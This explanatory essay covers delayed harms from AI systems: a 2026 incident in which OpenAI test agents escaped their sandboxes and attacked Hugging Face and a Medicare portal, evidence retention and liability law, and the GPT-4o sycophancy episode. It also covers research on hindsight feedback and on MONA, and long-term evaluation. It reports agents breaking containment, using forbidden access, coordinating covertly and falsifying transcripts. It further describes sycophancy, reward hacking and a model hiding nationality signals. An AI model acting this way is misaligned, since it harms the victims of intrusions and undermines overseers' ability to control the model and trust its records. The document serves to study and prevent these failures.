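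OpenAI then waited another 29 days to tell the agency. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete. OpenAI conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

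The notice went to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They read it about 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Of the 89 days between the intrusion and that evening, up to 55 passed before anyone noticed. For at least 29 more, OpenAI knew and the agency didn't. The agency took the remaining five. The wait for disclosure was part of the repair delay because the agency couldn't fix a weakness it didn't know about.

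### Hugging Face

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company itself detected the attack earlier that week, through monitoring software that uses language models to separate real warnings from routine noise. It could tell from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model was behind it.

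On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI received an internal alert about unusual activity in its research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But while investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials (the keys and passwords that give access to a system) among files the agents had stored on an outside service. When they told Hugging Face on 20 July, it had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, it had also found the same account on the outside service and the network name of an OpenAI server.

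The match therefore required records from both companies and some luck. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI would not have had that alert to investigate.

| Stage | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion until someone noticed | Up to 55 days | About 2 to 4 days |
| Noticing until someone identified the agent | None | About 5 to 7 days |
| Identification until the system's owner knew | At least 29 days | Same day |

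The Hugging Face column looks good partly because it starts with the attack. OpenAI had seen its agents get around their restrictions much earlier. The agents were taking tests in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them away from each other and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity that responders traced to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after another alert, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server. The responders took the server offline and rebuilt it, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

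The length of the delay depends on what counts as the fault. OpenAI identified the attack nine days after it began, but people there had been looking at symptoms of the agents' tendency to break out of their sandboxes for almost eight weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats that tendency as the fault. OpenAI partly agrees, accepting in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May.

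OpenAI also says that the monitor it has since deployed, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitor with this incident in mind, so its performance on this incident is weak evidence of how well it would detect another.

### Records that survive

To trace a harm to an AI system, an investigator needs a record of what happened, a link from the recorded action to a particular model and the organisation running it, and an argument that the harm would not have happened without that action. All of these get harder to supply as time passes.

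Organisations delete records on a schedule, and repairs can also destroy them. When OpenAI rebuilt its server in July, it also wiped the agents' message board. It had first copied the old server's storage, and its published timeline goes back to a file that an agent wrote on 20 April. A team in more of a hurry might have skipped the copy and lost the records from those months.

The victim's records matter too. After reading OpenAI's email, Services Australia went through its own logs to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI described. An agency that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had none left from 18 June and would have had to rely on OpenAI's account.

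Even when records are complete, someone has to read them, and AI has made this both harder and easier. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days by using language models to read the log. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used an open model on its own computers. For OpenAI's side of the events, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable".

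METR also found that the agents had tried to falsify the evidence. They wrongly believed that the test's automatic scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they looked for ways to alter or delete the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages. All the falsification it saw was small in scale, although a reviewer who relies on transcripts would tend to miss the most successful cases. Records that an agent can't reach, such as the victim's, can be used to check the agent's own, but only while both exist.

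### From an action to a model and its operator

Stolen credentials, an account and a server name connected OpenAI to the attack, but none of these was intended to identify an agent. Developers could give each agent an identifier to present to every system it uses. This would help trace agents that behave as intended and do harm by mistake. But an agent that is getting around its restrictions may not present its identifier, and the agents in July reached Hugging Face through other services. An identifier that the developer's network attaches to all outgoing traffic would be harder to avoid, as long as the agent has no other way out of the network.

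Identifying the operator is easier than identifying the model or the individual agent. OpenAI had given many of its test runs the same credential, so the credential alone couldn't show which run had used it. The agents chose their own names on the message board, and some took over names from others. METR's investigators at first thought one common name referred to a phase of a project and learned only on their third visit that it belonged to an agent. Two models took part in the attack. On 19 July, agents running a third model regained control of an OpenAI server with material that earlier agents had left behind.

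Compensation may require only the operator's name, but fixing the fault requires tracing the harm to a model, because the developer has to know which tendency to correct and which versions have it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This could take weeks or months even when everything is still available.

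After several years, much of the evidence may be gone. Developers replace models every few months, and a company that has deleted an old version can't run it again. OpenAI shut down the model that had led the attack but kept copies in restricted storage, so running it again remains possible. Staff also leave and forget, and a company that ran the agent may have closed. Changes to code are easier to trace because code history preserves the date and author of each one, whereas an action in someone else's system leaves a permanent record only if somebody decides to keep one.

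### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

Under the usual legal standard, the *but-for test*, a defendant's action caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the Hugging Face attack. If any one of them had been missing, another would probably have done its share, so almost none of them meets the standard individually. OpenAI's whole set of tests does meet it, because without those tests these agents would not have attacked.

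OpenAI might still have argued that someone else would have broken in, since the agents started with credentials that were already exposed on the internet, where any criminal could have found them. This argument is weak for events that spanned three days in July, because the log shows who broke in. It is stronger when harm appears much later. Suppose the customer of the invented invoicing company receives a fraudulent demand ten years after the leak instead of within three weeks. If there is a 10% chance each year that some other leak exposes the same invoice, the chance of at least one such leak in ten years is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The company's page may still have caused the fraud, but the customer would struggle to prove it.

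Experiments can answer some of these questions while the model and its surroundings still exist. OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during a cybersecurity evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's own result suggests that the test conditions contributed heavily to the attacks. Running such a comparison in 2040 would require the 2026 model, the test and the software.

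Knowing who caused a harm doesn't settle what should be done about it. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under American computer-crime law, even though the company had admitted that its agents carried out the attack.

### Logs for six months, claims for 25 years

The EU's AI Act will require companies that provide or use a *high-risk* AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device, to keep the logs it automatically generates for at least six months, if they control those logs. Other laws may require longer or shorter periods. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review.

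The Act would do little in cases like those of 2026. It largely exempts research and testing before release, and an agent that searches the web or writes code doesn't count as high-risk merely because it could break into a computer system.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive works on a much longer timescale. It lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that enter the market after 9 December 2026.

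| Rule | Length | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping logs of a high-risk system (AI Act) | At least 6 months | The Act names none; presumably the logged event |
| Bringing a claim (Directive) | 3 years | When the injured person knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable |
| Outer limit for claims (Directive) | 10 years | When the product entered the market |
| Outer limit if an injury was slow to appear (Directive) | 25 years | When the product entered the market |

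Suppose an AI system for planning radiotherapy enters the market in January 2029 and sets too high a dose for a patient that March. In 2043 she develops a cancer that the extra radiation caused. Because her injury was slow to appear, she can sue until January 2054, provided she does so within three years of learning the relevant facts. But the provider could have deleted the system's log from that March in September 2029, about 14 years before she fell ill. The AI Act requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system enters the market, so until 2039 she could have found out how the system was designed. Her hospital may have kept the treatment record for longer under other laws, but an AI system used outside medicine may have no such second record.

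The Directive partly eases this problem. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they presume that the product was defective. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. But a company has to disclose only the evidence it has, and it is unclear how courts will treat a company that lawfully deleted its logs after six months.

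The 25-year limit applies only to personal injury. The Directive also covers some damage to property and private data, but those claims expire after ten years, however late the damage appears. Companies can't claim under the Directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it.

Long time limits for bringing claims also have drawbacks. A company can't insure itself cheaply against claims over products it sold a generation ago. The loss of records doesn't always favour the defendant, because the company may no longer have the evidence that would clear it.

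### When nobody knows whose product it was

Sometimes a claimant can show what kind of product harmed her but not who made it. The best-known legal answer is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1980. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone, while pregnant with her, and Sindell developed a tumour as an adult. About 200 companies had made DES, and by the time the tumour appeared, she could not show which one had made her mother's pills.

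In an earlier Californian case, two hunters had fired carelessly and one had hit a man, so each hunter had to prove that the shot wasn't his. That rule didn't cover Sindell's claim, because both hunters were in court, whereas she was suing only some of the companies that might have made the pills. The court instead created *market-share liability*. If a claimant sues companies that together supplied a substantial share of the market, each must pay the part of her damages that matches its share of that market, unless it proves that it could not have made the product that harmed her. With damages of $1 million, a company that had sold 30% of the DES would pay $300,000.

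Under the rule, a company may pay the wrong amount in every case and still pay about the right amount overall. If a company made 30% of the pills and all the pills were equally dangerous, it caused about 30% of the injuries. Paying 30% of every claim costs it about as much as paying in full for the injuries it caused. This works because the manufacturers made DES to the same formula. The dissenting judges objected that a company could have to pay a person it had never harmed. Other American courts have often refused to extend the rule to products that vary, such as lead paint pigments.

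Suppose three developers supply all the agents that could have caused a harm, and the damages come to $1 million.

| Developer | Share of use | Harmful actions per million uses | Share of harm caused | Payment by market share | Payment by harm caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 25% | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| B | 30% | 1 | 15% | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| C | 20% | 6 | 60% | $200,000 | $600,000 |

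Developer C causes most of the harm but pays the least. Under market-share liability, it gains when nobody knows whose agent was responsible, so it has a reason to oppose better records. Developers A and B would pay half as much if good logs showed whose agent had caused each harm. A court could correct the imbalance by weighting each developer's share by its failure rate, but when symptoms take years to appear, nobody knows the failure rates of recent models.

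"Share of use" is also hard to define. A court could count users, tasks or computing time, and each would give a different answer. Nobody knows how often people run models they have downloaded to their own computers. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face had never been on sale, so it had no market share.

The requirement that products be identical is easiest to meet when many companies run copies of the same published model. But a claimant who knows which model caused the harm also knows its developer, so she can often sue the developer and doesn't need market-share liability. The rule would be useful mainly if the developer had gone out of business, or had released the model free of charge outside any commercial activity, which the Directive exempts. The claimant could then seek damages from the companies that ran the model. If their settings and safeguards differed, the problem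 shown in the table would return.

The Directive has no market-share rule. If a claimant can't identify a manufacturer or another liable company in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one, and the distributor becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month. This helps a person who knows where she got the product, but not someone whose data an unknown agent stole. Member states may also set up compensation schemes for people who have nobody to sue.

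### The price of keeping records longer

The obvious remedy is to keep logs for as long as people can sue. The cost of storage is probably not the main obstacle. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a billion runs of one megabyte each would cost $120,000 for six months and $6 million for 25 years. Long transcripts would cost more, but a large developer could afford to keep them.

Privacy is a more serious problem, because chatbot logs may contain medical symptoms, family quarrels and business secrets, often about people who never used the chatbot. EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need it, and if a possible lawsuit in 2050 counted as a need, they could keep almost anything. A rule requiring longer retention would be meant to help a few injured people, but it would also give thieves, and governments with a court order,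 more time to obtain information about everyone else.

Old records can help attackers too. The agents that regained control of OpenAI's server on 19 July used keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage that anyone on the system could read. An intrusion log may contain the same kind of material, which is one reason Hugging Face was glad to analyse its log on its own computers.

A developer could instead keep different parts of a record for different periods. For each run, it could store the date, the model version, the operator and a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from the full log that would no longer match if anyone altered the log. At 200 bytes, each entry would take up one five-thousandth of the space of the full log. The entries contain no conversations, but an entry that points to a customer is still personal data. The developer would delete the full log after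 a year or two unless someone had reported a problem, and would keep one copy of each retired model.

With such an entry, the radiotherapy patient could find out in 2043 which version had planned her treatment, and if her hospital still had her scans, an expert could rerun that version on them. If an agent had acted on a website that no longer exists, the entry would show who ran the agent and when, but not what it did there.

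## Evaluations that end before the costs arrive: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Good records help people find the cause of a harm after it appears. But developers have to decide whether to release a new version long before then, usually after a test that lasts days or weeks. If a change's benefits appear during the test and its harms appear afterwards, the test results will favour the change.

Suppose a company compares two versions of a product. Version A gains 1 point of value a day, while version B gains 1.5 points a day but loses 100 points on day 60.

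| Length of test | Version A | Version B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 | 45 | B |
| 90 days | 90 | 35 | A |
| 365 days, if the loss happens once | 365 | 447.5 | B |
| 365 days, if the loss recurs every 60 days | 365 | −52.5 | A |

B is 15 points ahead on day 30, so the 30-day result is accurate, and adding more users wouldn't reveal the later loss. A longer test isn't always better. If the loss happens only once, B catches up again on day 200, so a company that stopped testing after 90 days would wrongly reject it. The right length depends on when the losses occur and whether they recur, which the company may not know.

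### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update went wrong. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

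The tests before release gave little warning. The model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran *A/B tests*, in which a company gives some users a new version and compares their results with those of users on the old one, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update.

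The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

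That explanation is plausible, but neither post gives figures showing that people who liked the answers at first later regretted them. People noticed the flattery quickly. Testers sensed something was off before the release, and OpenAI reversed the update within about five days. A short test would miss harms that come later, such as a user losing a friend after sending an angry letter that the chatbot praised.

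The choice of measure may have mattered as much as the length of the test. A thumbs-up records whether somebody liked an answer, and a person who enjoys flattery may keep clicking it for months. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the test results over the expert testers. If he is right, OpenAI already had the warning it needed on the day of the release. But a milder change that no tester could detect might have stayed in use much longer.

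OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Users haven't had time to experience that satisfaction before a release, so a company needs some way to estimate it.

### Showing evaluators what happened next

One possibility is to simulate the outcome and show it to people before they rate the AI system. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with a simulated shopping adviser. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three products to choose from. The adviser can see each product's price and eight features, but the customer has to ask about them. She then buys one product or nothing.

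Her *true utility* is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product that lacks the feature she needs. If the product has the feature, her utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, so the best purchase scores 1.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation. The *foresight value* is the utility a person expects, given what she believes when the conversation ends. The *hindsight value* is the utility expected under a model of the world that the conversation hasn't influenced.

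Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. A dishonest adviser says that the cheapest one does, and the customer is 90% sure of it. If she buys it, the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1. An honest adviser tells her that none is suitable, so she buys nothing and both values are 0. The lie therefore gets a higher rating than the honest answer in foresight, but a lower one in hindsight.

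For training, a language model played the customers and judged which of two conversations was better. One adviser learned from judgements made immediately after the conversation, and others from judgements made after the simulated customer had found out whether the purchase met her requirement. The table gives results for one of the two small models tested, with satisfaction and utility both on a scale from −1 to 1.

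| What the adviser learned from | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Judgements after a larger model simulated the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Judgements after the adviser's own model simulated the outcome | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate judgements continued, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of simulated customers bought a product without the feature they needed, because no other outcome scores below zero. Training on hindsight judgements made the adviser less popular but more useful, even when a weaker model simulated the outcomes.

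Liang and colleagues then tested two trained advisers on 200 people recruited online. Each participant rated an adviser from 1 to 5, learned whether any purchase met the requirement, and rated the adviser again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
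| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that stopped at the first rating would have found the two advisers almost equal, with the worse one slightly ahead.

However, both models were small, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the customers who shaped their training were simulated. The researchers gave the 200 participants their shopping requirements and showed them answers written in advance. The outcome was also a single fact that anyone could check, whereas career advice has many consequences over many years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture such complex cases. Evaluators who rely on simulated hindsight won't see a harm that the simulation leaves out.

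They also prove a limit on how much a finite period of hindsight can miss. If an evaluator sees *N* steps of the outcome, the error in comparing two systems is at most

γ^(*N*+1) · *R* / (1 − γ),

where *R* is the difference between the best and worst possible reward in one step, and γ is the value of a reward that arrives one step later as a fraction of its value now. As a share of the largest possible difference between the two systems, the error is at most γ^(*N*+1). If γ is 0.99 a day, 30 days of hindsight could miss up to 73% of that difference, while a year could miss only about 2.5%. An evaluator who cares about the distant future therefore needs a long simulation.

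### Approval without outcomes

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method that is nearly the opposite. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is designed to keep real outcomes out of the overseer's judgement (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an AI system earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject, and mainly addresses plans in which an early step makes a later reward easier to get.

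Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the rewards that follow it. MONA trains it only on the immediate reward and an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The AI system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that a bad program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did poorly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Under MONA, the model got no reward in the first step for making the second step easier. Its programs worked better, although its measured reward was lower.

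In a podcast interview, Filan asked MONA co-author David Lindner why an overseer would mark down trivial tests that were correct. Lindner replied that the model rating the tests had probably given thorough ones higher scores, although the researchers had told it to judge correctness. They hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA's success in this experiment may therefore depend on an overseer that rates the first step of a bad plan at least slightly lower than other first steps.

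Liang and colleagues give evaluators outcomes because they distrust the evaluators' predictions. Another of the MONA experiments shows why Farquhar and colleagues trust predictions over measured outcomes. A model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this, but the hidden signals returned when the researchers based the approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model went on to make.

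Which method is safer depends on what people can judge more reliably. In the shop, the outcome measured exactly what the customer needed, but her prediction was easy to manipulate. In the loan experiment, the measure of a good outcome was wrong, and rewarding it taught the model to discriminate. Both methods miss many late failures, because the outcome hasn't happened yet and nobody foresees it. A reviewer who overlooked the missing check on the invoice page would have approved the code under MONA too.

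Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering answer earns its reward in a single step. They would rather address it by improving oversight than by using hindsight. Their method also rules out good plans that the overseer can't understand. They thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones.

### Making coding agents live with their own code

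Developers can sometimes make a later problem appear sooner instead of simulating it. Most coding benchmarks test a program once, so they don't measure how hard it will be to extend. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives new requirements and its own earlier code, but no record of the conversation in which it wrote that code.

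In one problem, an agent has to build a tool that searches program files, at first only those written in Python. The second stage adds two more languages and the fifth adds another three. The agent has to rewrite much of the tool if it assumed Python throughout its first version, but not if it kept the language-specific parts separate.

None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages. This measure is strict because each stage repeats the tests from earlier ones, so one early bug can make every later stage fail. When only the new tests counted, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages. Across the models, the share of stages that passed tests of basic functions fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end.

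Orlanski and colleagues also measured *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They weight each function by

complexity × √(number of lines),

where complexity counts the separate paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 20 × 10 = 200, and the small ones together weigh 10 × 4 × 5 = 200, so erosion is 50%.

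It averaged 68% in the agents' code and 34% in 473 human projects. It rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects. Instructions to avoid bloated code improved the agents' initial code, but generally didn't stop it from getting worse over time.

The comparison with people is imperfect because a stage adds a substantial feature, while a human commit may change only a few lines. Part of the fall in the pass rate may also come from later stages being harder, not from bad early decisions.

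*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts with real projects instead. Each of its 100 tasks covers a period of a project's history, on average 233 days and 71 commits. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent works out what the code still lacks compared with the later version, and another writes the changes. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) used a published release of the benchmark that has 226 tasks.

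Their score gives later rounds more weight. If *a*ᵢ is the progress measured after round *i*, the score is

Σ γ^*i* *a*ᵢ / Σ γ^*i*,

where γ, unlike the discount in the shopping study, is at least 1. Suppose one agent scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 over three rounds, and another scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. With equal weights (γ = 1), the first agent wins by 0.40 to 0.37. With γ = 1.5, the second wins by 0.41 to 0.36. Rankings of real models changed too. Those from OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax slipped as later rounds gained weight, while those from Kimi, GLM and Qwen rose.

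Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking something that had worked before. Only two models, both Claude Opus, managed more than half. Orlanski and colleagues object that agents that start with human-written code never face the consequences of their own early design decisions. SWE-CI can still show whether agents damage someone else's design.

Both benchmarks reduce months of development to a much shorter test by giving the agent the next requirement immediately. This works because a poor design causes problems when someone changes the code, however much time has passed. Problems that depend on users changing their habits are harder to reproduce in a short test.

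### Advertising experiments that wait for users to adapt

Google met this problem in search advertising long before chatbots. Showing more advertisements on a search page raises revenue at once, but the extra ones tend to be worse, and people gradually learn to ignore advertisements. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) distinguishes the effect during an experiment from the effect once users have changed their behaviour. It calls learning to ignore advertisements *ads blindness* and learning to notice them more *ads sightedness*.

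Suppose extra advertisements raise the number of clicks by 5%, but after some months users have become 8% less likely to click. The number of clicks is then 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 of the original, a loss of 3.4%. To measure the change in users' behavior separately, a company can show one group more advertisements than another for three months and then show both groups the same number. If the first group still clicks less, its members have learned to ignore advertisements.

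According to *Focus on the Long-term* (glinden, 2022), the research led Google to halve advertising on mobile devices because fewer ads earned more in the long run. The cut also made the product more pleasant, but Google had a financial reason to look for this particular harm. Companies can't rely on revenue to reveal harm to users who keep using the product.

Long experiments suit settings that stay in place, such as the number of advertisements on a page. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it would probably have replaced any one version before a six-month test of it ended. A company could instead test a design choice across versions. For example, it could train every new model both with and without the thumbs-up signal and keep each user in the same group. That would be expensive, and some users would spend months with the worse model.

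### Predicting the long run from early signs

A company that can't wait may try to predict the long-term effect. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes the simplest method, which is to multiply the short-term effect by a conversion factor. In the example with versions A and B, a factor of 3 would turn B's 15-point lead after 30 days into a predicted 45-point lead after 90 days, when A is actually 55 points ahead. Multiplying by a positive factor can't change which version is ahead, so the company needs other early measures.

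Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several of them:

1. In older data that contain both early and late outcomes, analysts work out how the early ones together predict the late one.
2. In the new experiment, they record the early outcomes for people who received the change and people who didn't.
3. They calculate a predicted late outcome, the *surrogate index*, for each person. The difference between the two groups' averages is the estimated long-term effect.

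Athey and colleagues tested this on a job-training programme in California whose nine-year results they already knew. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years, with a statistical error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. In a business example, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that an index gave estimates after the first month that were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

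The method relies on the *surrogacy assumption*, which holds that once analysts know a person's early outcomes and background, knowing whether she received the change doesn't help them predict her late outcome. Bernard, in *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data*, explains that a set of early measures is more likely to satisfy this assumption than any single one. But the assumption fails if the change affects the late outcome in a way that none of the early measures captures, and it can fail if something unrecorded influences both the early and late outcomes. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists a further condition, that early outcomes predict late ones in the new experiment as they did in the older data.

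Suppose, in a chatbot company's past data, users who made one extra visit a week in their first month made 30 more visits over the following year. A new, flattering version adds one visit a week, so the index predicts 30 more visits. But some users act on its bad advice, regret it and leave after six months, so the average user makes ten fewer visits over the year. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls this combination of higher early engagement and lower long-term retention the *surrogate paradox*. Medical researchers have met the same problem when using early test results as a substitute for survival.

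More data from earlier versions wouldn't correct the prediction if those versions didn't flatter people in this way. The company would need an early measure of what happens between the flattery and the harm, such as asking users two weeks later whether they had followed the advice and how it had turned out.

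## Slow effects of chatbots on users' beliefs, wellbeing and skills

Some changes in users are too gradual for a survey two weeks later to detect. Suppose a man starts asking a chatbot to write his difficult messages to his sister. The first message reads well and saves him half an hour. Two years later, he no longer trusts himself to write one, and he and his sister speak less than they used to. No single conversation with the chatbot caused this, and he has no record of how things were before. Even if he notices the change, he can't tell whether the chatbot caused it or whether he turned to the chatbot because the relationship was already in trouble.

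Slow changes in users may go unnoticed even when researchers study many people, whereas the flattery of the GPT-4o update was noticed. Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't show whether a chatbot caused the differences between them, because people choose how much they use it, and lonely people may choose to use it more. The best remedy is to assign people to different chatbots at random and measure their beliefs, wellbeing or skills before and after.

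### Why small effects need long, large studies

Even if a chatbot has no effect, the averages of two random groups will differ slightly by chance. This chance difference shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving the size of the effect that researchers want to detect quadruples the number of people they need. A common rule of thumb for the number in each group is

*n* ≈ 16 / *d*²,

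where *d* is the effect in *standard deviations*, a measure of how much people typically differ from the average. With that many people, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*. An effect of 0.2 requires 400 people in each group, an effect of 0.1 requires 1,600, and an effect of 0.05 requires 6,400.

If an effect builds up over time, a longer study needs fewer people to detect it. Suppose a chatbot makes its users lonelier by 0.02 standard deviations each month.

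| Length of study | Effect by the end | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.02 | 40,000 |
| 3 months | 0.06 | 4,400 |
| 6 months | 0.12 | 1,100 |
| 12 months | 0.24 | 280 |

The surfacing delay therefore depends on the size of the study. A study with 40,000 people in each group can measure the change after a month, while one with 280 in each group needs a year.

Measuring people at the start also reduces the number of participants a study needs. If starting scores have a correlation of 0.8 with final scores, adjusting for them removes 64% of the variation in final scores and cuts the required sample by the same proportion. But researchers can no longer collect starting scores from people who began using chatbots years ago. Long studies also lose participants, and if an effect fades, waiting makes it harder to detect.

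### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

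People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. However, the researchers did not assign how much time each person spent with it. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made a participant both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend hours with a chatbot.

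The researchers did randomly assign the type of chatbot, and those results were less worrying. People who used a voice chatbot were less dependent on it than people who used text, and slightly less lonely, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than a free choice of topic did. These comparisons adjust for time spent, which the type of chatbot itself affected. People used the engaging voice chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day and the text chatbot for 4.4. Adjusting for a consequence of the assignment can reintroduce the bias that random assignment is meant to remove.

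Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the results can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain this.

### Liking fades while attachment grows

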